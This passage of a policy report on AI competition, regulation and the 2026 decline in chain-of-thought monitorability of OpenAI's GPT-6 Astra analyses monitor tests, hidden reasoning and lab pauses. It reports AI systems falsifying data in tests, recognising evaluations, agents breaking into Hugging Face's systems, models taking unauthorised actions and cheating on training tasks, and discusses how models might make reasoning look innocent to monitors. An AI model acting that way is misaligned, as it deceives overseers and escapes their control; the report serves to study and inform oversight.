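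The pressure of competition was more obvious in the debate over general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for them. President Emmanuel Macron of France, home of the AI company Mistral, warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced. The final Act imposed binding duties on the models' developers anyway, mostly concerning documentation, testing and risk management. A code of practice that companies can use to show compliance mentions transparency of chain-of-thought reasoning, but only as an example of an emerging safeguard.

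The Act also exempts AI that governments use solely for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's main law on AI therefore does not require explanations in the area where states compete most directly, though European armed forces may have their own rules.

In July 2025, after leaders of dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year pause in the EU's AI rules, a European Commission spokesman said there would be none. In November, the Commission proposed delaying the duties for uses such as hiring and lending from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

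The Commission postponed the duty of transparency but did not propose abolishing it. Officials gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready, which would have been a problem even if Europe had no rivals. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also said that rigid rules were holding European companies back. Her reason better supports the argument that competition pushes explainable AI aside, but she was complaining about the cost of complying with many digital rules, not claiming that interpretable systems perform worse.

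### What China requires

In some respects, Chinese law requires more explanation of AI than American federal law does. Since November 2021, China's data protection law has let people demand an explanation when an automated decision significantly affects them, and refuse decisions that a machine makes alone. Trump's statement to reporters in July that China had "virtually no controls" on AI is therefore wrong as a description of Chinese law.

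Rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos for users, followed in March 2022. Companies must tell users about an algorithm's basic principles and main mechanisms and let them turn off personalised recommendations. If an algorithm can shape public opinion, its owner must also file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules encourage companies to make their algorithms more explainable but set no standard for the explanations.

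China has applied a similar approach to generative AI since August 2023. Companies that offer it to the public must take steps to make their services more transparent and explain their training data and algorithms to regulators who ask. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. An earlier draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee. As officials tried to help the industry grow, they relaxed this rule in the final version to require effective measures to improve accuracy. They also exempted research that companies do not offer to the public. Regulators said they wanted to give equal weight to development and security.

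Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content with both visible notices and hidden data in the file. These labels show that a machine made a picture or text, but not why the machine produced it.

None of these rules requires anyone to understand a language model's internal computation. Much of their purpose is political control, since they require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". A company that explains its algorithm to a censor has not necessarily explained it to users. It is also hard to judge from the rules' text how strictly officials enforce the duties to explain. Still, China has been able to compete in AI while placing many demands on its companies.

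Trump's description is more accurate for dangerous capabilities. When government testers in Britain and the United States asked Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, to attempt cyberattacks, its safeguards did not stop it.

### How far behind China is

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Shen (2026) reported that analysts thought the model could narrow the American lead within weeks. On 23 July, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). Their main purpose was to measure the model's ability.

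One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in exploiting each one. In the other test, the model attacks a simulated company network, a task that takes a human expert about 20 hours. The average score for leading American models on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

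| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that let the model run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through the network attack | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed in ten attempts | 1 | Up to 7 |

That is a large gap, but the testers called their assessment preliminary. It covered only hacking, and they based Kimi K3's overall score on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models. Kimi K3 was also clearly better than GLM-5.2, which a month earlier had been the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) for hacking. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack on average.

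A broader American evaluation estimated the lead at about eight months. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the gap appeared to be only two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that were not public.

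The gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent on one mathematics competition and GPT-5.5 scored 100, but on CAISI's hacking challenges they scored 32 and 71 percent. CAISI combines the results on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds that a model solves a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

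British testers found that closed models had a smaller lead in hacking, and that it was shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, while the gap for most of 2025 was six to ten months. The testers warned that their result did not show whether open models would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3's results suggest that it had not matched those jumps by July.

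The American government has sometimes been slow to find out how large the lead is. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department writes in Just Security that CAISI tested an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1, within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months. Officials who argue that the country must not slow down because China is close should want such results published promptly.

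The best estimates for mid-2026 therefore put China between four and eight months behind. Whether that leaves room for AI that people can understand depends on the size of the safety tax. Suppose that the computing power available to developers grows fourfold each year, and that capability depends only on computing power. A tax of T, written as a fraction, then sets a developer back by this many months:

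delay = 12 × log(1 + T) / log(4)

In the invented example, a smaller model that reasons for longer needs 50 percent more computation, which delays its developer by about 3.5 months. If the rival has no such delay, a developer that leads by eight months keeps more than half its lead, and one that leads by four months keeps about two weeks. Models with readable circuits need at least 100 times as much computation, which means a delay of about 40 months or more. No recent estimate of the American lead comes close to that.

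A constant tax causes a constant delay, so a country whose tax stays at 50 percent does not fall further behind each year. The delay would grow if the tax rose, which could happen if opaque designs such as recurrent depth improved faster than readable ones.

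## September 2026: GPT-6 Astra and the loss of readable reasoning

Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company appeared to have traded some readable reasoning for better performance, as the competitive argument predicts. On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it and similar models reveal less of their thinking. The technique, recurrent depth, loops text through the same layers.

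The news came from an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development. Some people at OpenAI and elsewhere feared that developers who took the technique further would struggle to keep control of their models. OpenAI was limiting use of the technique so that Astra's chain of thought would stay readable.

### The alarm and the reply

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He initially thought that Astra did only a limited amount of hidden reasoning. He was more worried that OpenAI or a rival would scale the technique up until a model reasoned almost entirely in its internal numbers. Greenblatt had helped investigate an incident earlier in the summer in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face,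 a company that hosts AI models. He said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied about four hours after the story appeared. He wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains why this was reassuring. GPT-4, released in 2023, could do only a little reasoning before it had to write something down. If Astra is at most twice as deep, it must still write down much of its reasoning.

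Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrent depth. When Hashim asked for details, OpenAI referred him back to Pachocki's post. The post satisfied some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had said the report was very bad if true, now thought the change was minor. Others objected to any step towards less readable reasoning, because they wanted a norm against companies giving up monitorability for performance.

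Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people on both sides of the argument, including Pachocki, had helped write the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to report changes like this one. OpenAI was partly responsible for any confusion in the reporting, because it had not described the design itself.

### What OpenAI and the British government measured

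OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models. OpenAI used the same kind of tests as in its 2025 evaluation, in which a second model tries to work out what the first one did. This time, it compared monitors that could see only the chain of thought, only the model's actions and answers, or everything.

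Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra, but those that saw everything, as OpenAI's do in practice, generally did worse.

Most of the loss came from Astra writing less. It often left out the evidence that a monitor needed, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When it wrote more, most of the difference disappeared, though it remained in a few tests. The gap was especially large at medium reasoning effort, where Astra's chains of thought were much shorter than Sol's. A customer who wants a quick, cheap answer may therefore get the reasoning that is hardest to check.

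OpenAI also published results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Astra before its release. The table combines these with one of OpenAI's own measurements.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of mathematics problem solved half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Success at following instructions about how to write its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
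| The same ability in chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The times in the first row are how long a person takes to solve the problems. A model that can solve longer problems without writing out its reasoning can do more before a monitor has anything to read. The other rows measure controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its written reasoning. In OpenAI's test, a user might tell the model to reason only in lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. A model that can follow these harmless instructions might also be able to make its reasoning look innocent.

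AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate its result. It also found that Astra wrote its reasoning in a more compressed style than Sol did. People could generally follow it, but it contained more phrases whose meaning was unclear. Outsiders usually receive only a summary of the reasoning, and in AISI's longest simulated cyberattacks up to 80 percent of the summaries were missing.

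These results show that Astra has abilities that could help it avoid monitoring, but AISI did not test whether it would succeed. OpenAI tested this and found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when told to. But it found no sign that Astra could hide long reasoning inside ordinary text about something else. If a harmful task was hard enough to need a chain of thought, a monitor should still have been able to see that reasoning.

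### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI said it was confident in releasing Astra because its tests showed the model was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. OpenAI also began monitoring all use of Astra by outside customers in which the model can operate tools, which it said required significant computation. The company therefore accepted a safety tax on Astra, but used the extra computation to monitor the model rather than to make it easier to understand.

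However, some of the evidence that Astra is better aligned depends on monitoring, which had become less reliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitor catches 80 percent of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 60 percent of Astra's. If it flags Sol 100 times and Astra 50 times, the actual number of incidents is about 125 for Sol and 83 for Astra. Misbehaviour would then have fallen by about a third, even though flags fell by half.

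Tests of behaviour avoid this problem, but a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But at one high setting for reasoning effort, Astra mentioned in 41.1 percent of samples that it was being tested, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in them were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

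The improvement in alignment may well be real, but it is a weaker justification than it would have been for a model as easy to monitor as Sol. A readable chain of thought matters more when people cannot be sure that a model behaves the same way outside a test.

### The dispute over the cause

Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 paper, worked at OpenAI when it released Astra. He attributed the loss of monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to changes in architecture or to training that directly rewarded or penalised the chain of thought. Pachocki had also said that monitorability was declining for reasons that did not depend on the architecture.

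In the system card, OpenAI was "quite confident" only that architectural changes did not account for the increase in controllability. It did not say the same about Astra's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, which is where recurrent depth would be expected to help most. OpenAI reported that the two abilities had risen together, so a cause of one could be connected with the other, but the correlation does not establish this.

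Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind*, an essay that also called for voluntary slowdowns, that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". He attributed this to a combination of three changes. Models had become better at reasoning about their own reasoning, they could do more without writing anything, and they spent more of their time communicating with people, using tools and working with other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to separate the text they train from the reasoning they leave alone. The third change comes partly from customer demand, since a model that works with people and tools is more useful than one that only solves puzzles.

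The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that general capability explains much, but not all, of the loss. Based on the trend in earlier models, he would have expected Astra to solve problems of about five to nine minutes without writing out its reasoning. AISI's figure was 30.9 minutes, three to six times as long. As far as he could tell, nobody had predicted such a large decline in monitorability.

Mowshowitz also points to a reversal in OpenAI's results. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented low controllability as reassuring, and the company's research at the time showed that reinforcement learning reduced it further. In Astra, controllability rose during reinforcement learning. More of the same training should not have reversed the effect, so something else had probably changed too. He suggests recurrent depth, other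 changes in training, or accidental pressure on the chain of thought, which he says had already happened at Anthropic.

Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 doesn't rule out a substantial effect from the architecture. OpenAI has not published how deep Sol is. If Sol were half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra twice as deep, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, and Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. The true difference is probably much smaller, but even a small one could matter. Experiments with open-weight models suggest that increasing the number of layers by a factor of 1.3 doubles the length of problem a model can solve without writing. At that rate, doubling the layers would increase it by

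2^(log 2 / log 1.3) ≈ 6.2 times

The increase from Sol to Astra was about 8.6 times. The researchers who ran the experiments were not very confident in the figure of 1.3, and running the same layers again probably helps less than adding new ones. The calculation therefore shows only that Pachocki's number is compatible with a large contribution from recurrent depth, not that recurrent depth caused the jump.

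### The November study

OpenAI returned to the question on 10 November. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues including Pachocki, covers four possible causes: the quality of the base model, its architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models. It examines how each affects the same two abilities, solving problems without a chain of thought and controlling what goes into one.

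They measured the quality of a base model by its perplexity, which shows how well it predicts text before developers train it to reason. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(−average of log p)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Developers aim for lower perplexity in the first stage of training, and achieving it usually makes a model better at almost everything.

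| What changes | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Lower perplexity in the base model | Better reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Some changes in architecture | Better reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the chain of thought |
| Training data written by models | Can increase control over the chain of thought |

Wang and colleagues concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers make them more intelligent, though they called the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning could still write it out by default.

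The study supports both sides of the September dispute. A better base model can reduce the need for written reasoning without any new architecture, as OpenAI said, but architecture can also contribute, as Mowshowitz said. The study is also consistent with OpenAI's narrower claim about Astra, because architecture affected reasoning without text but not controllability.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that perplexity and silent reasoning are strongly correlated. That makes the general explanation more convincing, but newer models usually differ from older ones in many ways at once, including size, data and design. To divide Astra's loss among the causes, OpenAI would need to train a similar model without recurrent depth and compare the two. It has the means to do this, at least on a smaller scale, and outsiders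 do not.

### Whether OpenAI traded readability away

A requirement counts as traded away if there was a known alternative, a decision, and a reason given at the time. Whether Astra meets this test depends on what caused its loss of readable reasoning.

Recurrent depth fits the competitive argument best. OpenAI could have used an ordinary transformer, and its staff knew that the technique threatened readable reasoning, since they limited it for that reason. Hashim says the technique is commercially attractive because a developer can get more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model. OpenAI has not publicly said why it used the technique. It says the effect on monitorability was minor, so if it traded readability for performance, it gave up a little and apparently declined to give up much more. The competitive argument would not lead us to expect that limit, unless more loops would not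 have improved Astra anyway.

If the loss of readable reasoning came from a better base model, it is harder to describe as a trade of readability for capability. OpenAI had known since 2025 that it could make reasoning easier to monitor by running a smaller model for longer. But if every improvement in prediction reduces the need for written reasoning, a developer could avoid the loss only by not building better models in the usual way. Competition would then push readable reasoning aside even if no developer chose an opaque design. Of the possible explanations, this one leaves the least hope that one company's restraint could preserve readable reasoning.

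Reinforcement learning fails the test during training. OpenAI's research in March had given it reason to expect less controllability, and when it released Astra it was still trying to find out why controllability had increased instead. The same is true of model-written data. OpenAI has now published the effects of both, so it will have little excuse for not knowing about them with its next model.

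Whatever the cause, OpenAI knew about the loss of readable reasoning before it released the model, and could have delayed the release while it looked for a remedy. It decided not to, so the release itself passes the test. But the reason OpenAI published the same day was better alignment, not pressure from a rival. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release its best model and may have felt that pressure without mentioning it, but the public record does not show that it did.

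OpenAI also said it had no current plans to let developers switch off Astra's chain of thought completely, although Astra can do much more without one than earlier models could. Some customers would probably have liked the faster answers. OpenAI did not say whether it was withholding the setting for safety or because it thought the setting was not worth selling.

Further training may remedy the loss of monitorability. Anwar and colleagues, whose extra round of training recovered some of the monitorability lost to brief reasoning, also tried it on models that had lost monitorability in other ways, such as through training against a monitor. It helped in every case, and it also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been damaged. The method needs no monitor during training, so it should put less pressure on a model to deceive one. OpenAI says it is studying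 ways to encourage monitorability through training, but nobody has shown that they would work on a model as capable as Astra, or what the trade-offs would be.

### Whether readable reasoning was worth relying on

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that the chain of thought was always too fragile to be an acceptable backstop for long-term safety. He thought protecting it had been worthwhile, but he did not want to make it a principle that reasoning must stay readable to people. He thought efforts to understand models should go far beyond the text they write. He also objected to journalists revealing technical methods, because rivals could copy them and advance more quickly.

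If Achiam is right, a developer that lets the chain of thought become less readable is giving up a technique that would have failed anyway. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that this doesn't justify breaking a useful safeguard early, when nothing is ready to replace it. Achiam answered that the technique would eventually fail and was also an unsound foundation for safety.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, rejected the idea that interpretability research would make up for the loss of readable reasoning. He called the chain of thought the best current tool for safety and interpretability, and said that losing it "would be a major tragedy". He was not very worried about a model with twice the effective layers of GPT-4, but was more afraid of a gradual slide towards models with many loops.

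Nanda's argument is stronger for the near future. His warning that his own field is not ready deserves some weight, because the field would gain if companies had to rely on it. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had also just shown what people can learn from chains of thought. Achiam's objection matters more for long-term plans, and OpenAI's November study strengthens it, because companies cannot rely solely on a safeguard that weakens whenever models improve.

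An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted that methods for reading a model's internal activity would match or beat chain-of-thought monitors within a year. Greenblatt doubted this, and warned that internal methods might overtake chains of thought only because the chains had become almost worthless. People would also have to trust any new method. Anyone can read a sentence in which a model plans to cheat, but a judge or a minister would need an expert to interpret a pattern of internal numbers. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that capability must not advance at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it.

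### Counting hidden steps

One proposal is to limit, or at least disclose, a model's opaque serial depth, which is the number of steps it can take between words. For an ordinary transformer, a simple way to measure this is to count layers. The models in this table are invented.

| Design | Count | Layers in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with 60 layers | 60 | 60 |
| Looped model: 10 layers, then 20 layers run 3 times, then 10 layers | 10 + (20 × 3) + 10 | 80 |
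| The same looped model with the loop run 30 times | 10 + (20 × 30) + 10 | 620 |
| A 60-layer model that passes on internal numbers in place of words for 1,000 steps | 60 × 1,000 | 60,000 |

The first looped model has only 40 layers, but it can do a little more reasoning between words than the ordinary model with 60. Most researchers use "neuralese" only for designs like the last one, in which internal numbers replace the written chain of thought. OpenAI says that Astra does not work this way.

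The third row shows why Greenblatt was not fully reassured. To make an ordinary model deeper, a developer has to build and train a larger one. With some looped models, a developer can increase the number of loops after training, as Geiping and colleagues did. A company under pressure from a rival could make that change much more quickly, though extra loops would not always improve the results, as Ouro showed.

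Redwood Research has proposed that companies disclose the opaque serial depth of their models. Such a disclosure would have answered the main factual question about Astra on the first day. A depth count also has an advantage over monitorability tests because it follows from the model's design, so the model cannot change it by behaving differently when watched. For a looped model, companies would need to disclose both the number of loops they currently use and the largest number that works well.

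Disclosure would tell rivals something about a company's design, as Achiam worries, though a single number reveals much less than a description of the technique. Deciding what number is too high would also be hard. The safety researcher Fabien Roger once used a threshold of 100,000 sequential operations to decide whether an AI mainly reasons in text. GPT-3 uses about 400 operations in one pass, with several in each layer, so a model could run the equivalent of GPT-3 about 250 times before crossing that threshold. Geoffrey Irving of AISI objected to the threshold, and research on silent reasoning suggests that much smaller increases can matter.

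The greater weakness is that depth is only one cause of less readable reasoning. If OpenAI is right about Astra, a depth count would have missed most of its loss of readability. draganover proposes that laboratories also publish, as OpenAI has done, how the perplexity of their base models relates to the length of problem those models can solve without writing out their reasoning. Together, the two disclosures would help outsiders see whether a new model was less readable because of its design or because it was more capable in general.

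OpenAI has made a broader promise that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour extends to situations unlike its training. The promise covers any cause of a decline in monitoring, and lets OpenAI use other methods if chains of thought stop being informative. But the company did not say what the limit was or how it would measure it.

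That omission matters because monitorability can decline gradually. If a company allowed each new model to be 10 percent less monitorable than the one before, only 59 percent of the original level would remain after five models. A fixed minimum, measured with tests that outsiders could repeat, would prevent this. Without one, OpenAI's leaders, who want to sell the product, can decide after each set of results whether monitorability has fallen too far.

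### What other developers have done

Korbak said in September that he wanted the leading laboratories to jointly commit to never training a large recurrent model that people could not monitor, though he did not think Astra was such a model. His colleague Micah Carroll also wanted shared limits, and said that a race caused by a false belief about OpenAI would be "incredibly stupid". This concern makes sense if the race is a stag hunt, because a laboratory that thinks OpenAI has already given up readable reasoning has less reason to protect its own.

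Outside OpenAI, the published looped models are mostly research models, and they do not show developers racing to add more loops. The model by Geiping and colleagues usually ran its loop about 32 times in training, and Ouro ran its loop four times. Loopie, a July 2026 model with 20 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active for each token, runs its loop twice. For now, developers may gain more from a few loops in a large model than from many loops in a small one. Better training methods could change this, and results from models of this size may not hold for the largest ones.

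Other leading laboratories could be using recurrent depth without outsiders knowing. Developers rarely publish the architecture of their best models, and the public learned about Astra's from an anonymous source. A voluntary promise not to use the technique would be hard to check for the same reason.

Other developers' models can also become harder to monitor. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Claude models had much more control over their chains of thought than OpenAI's did until Astra caught up, and that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also had unusually good control. On 2 December, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reported that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in AISI's pre-release tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind that announcement, adds that some were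 weakening faster than AISI had expected when it warned about the problem in May.

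## August to December 2026: Attempts to slow down under competition

OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks before releasing it. On 6 August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

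The pause was narrower than the halt that OpenAI's framework had promised for a Critical model, because work that met the new rules continued. Holden Karnofsky had argued that people interpret uncertain test results in whatever way lets work continue, but OpenAI paused some work over a danger it had not confirmed. However, it faced a delay of weeks, while Karnofsky was writing about pauses that might last years.

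A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay Astra's release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the pause. The original release date was unclear, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release because of Astra's possible hacking ability and the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards in smaller runs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*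 (2026), OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development because of safety concerns.

OpenAI used some of the time to expand its monitoring with a system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimated that this added about 20 percent to the computation needed to run the models it monitored, twice the overhead that Jan Leike feared a competitive market would reject. If the same overhead applied to all of OpenAI's computation, the formula used earlier for the American lead over China would give a one-off delay of about 1.6 months. The true delay is probably shorter, because training also uses a lot of computation that needs no such monitoring.

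Anthropic reported its own pause on 31 August, after several incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during hacking tests. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks and had since resumed most of it.

Anthropic also disclosed an earlier slowdown that bears more directly on explainability. In the spring, it found that some training runs were accidentally rewarding or penalising the model's chain of thought. It was also adding new training tasks faster than it could check them for flaws that let a model cheat. In April it froze all changes to these tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks and reinstated those tasks only after fixing them.

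Anthropic gave up a month of changes partly to keep its models' reasoning informative, which we would not expect if competition pushed explainability aside. But the freeze probably also improved its products, since a model that learns to cheat in training is less useful to customers.

| Company | What it slowed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement learning tasks | About a month from April |
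| OpenAI | Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | From 7 August, with many jobs still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer, with some still paused on 31 August |
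| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced on 30 November, with no fixed end |

The summer pauses did not visibly slow the arrival of better models. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026" reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. A gain of 5 points in 67 days equals about 27 points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate. About a week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2. Both companies stayed in the race after pausing, but two or three models are too few to establish a new trend, and progress might have been faster without the pauses.

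The two companies also slowed down at about the same time, so neither lost much ground to the other. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players often copied a rival's unsafe choices, and companies may copy restraint too. But both companies were at least as likely to be responding to similar incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both were slowing some work but that "neither is stopping."

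### The letter and the two essays

Before these pauses, many people at the laboratories had said that no company could slow down by itself. In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion it wanted (Dawn). In late July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (later about 1,400) signed the public letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that companies and countries were under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

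The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. These might include ways to check whether a laboratory was keeping to an agreement. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped shape its language (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

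The signatories know the pressure on their companies better than outsiders do. But some, including Dario Amodei, run those companies, and it suits a chief executive to say that competition leaves no choice. The pauses in August showed that a company could slow some work for a few weeks without an agreement, but not that it could do so for a year.

Three days after Astra's release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, went further than the letter. In *An Alien Mind*, he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards, which he wanted governments or independent auditors to enforce. He also expected progress to depend increasingly on developers' confidence in their monitoring. If he is right, a laboratory that neglects understanding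 its models will eventually have to slow down or take risks it can no longer measure.

In the same essay, Pachocki said that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, because he thought this was the only way to stay at the frontier. He added that greatly speeding up research was not necessarily the right thing for everyone to do together, so he was describing a prisoner's dilemma that OpenAI was itself in. He thought the best argument for continuing quickly was that defenders would need powerful AI to protect them from other people's powerful AI.

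Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. He had thought that the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of that time. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a group of agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet by hijacking computers.

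He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

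The second step has a legal problem, since competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei said that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Altman replied that companies did not have to wait for a law or an exemption before dealing with safety. State legislators had already called on the laboratories, in a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), to agree immediately on a common pace.

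The federal government offered much less. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord is voluntary.

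### Fourteen days

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with firmer proposals. He asked for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how quickly AI could improve itself, and would hold back models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. He still thought stopping altogether was neither possible nor desirable.

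The limit on self-improvement would require a company to wait after training a more capable model before using it to improve the next one. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic would begin with 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Safety and security researchers could use the new model straight away.

The company would lose less than the full waiting period, because its researchers could keep working with the older model. If the wait is w days and research goes k times as fast with the new model as with the old one, then

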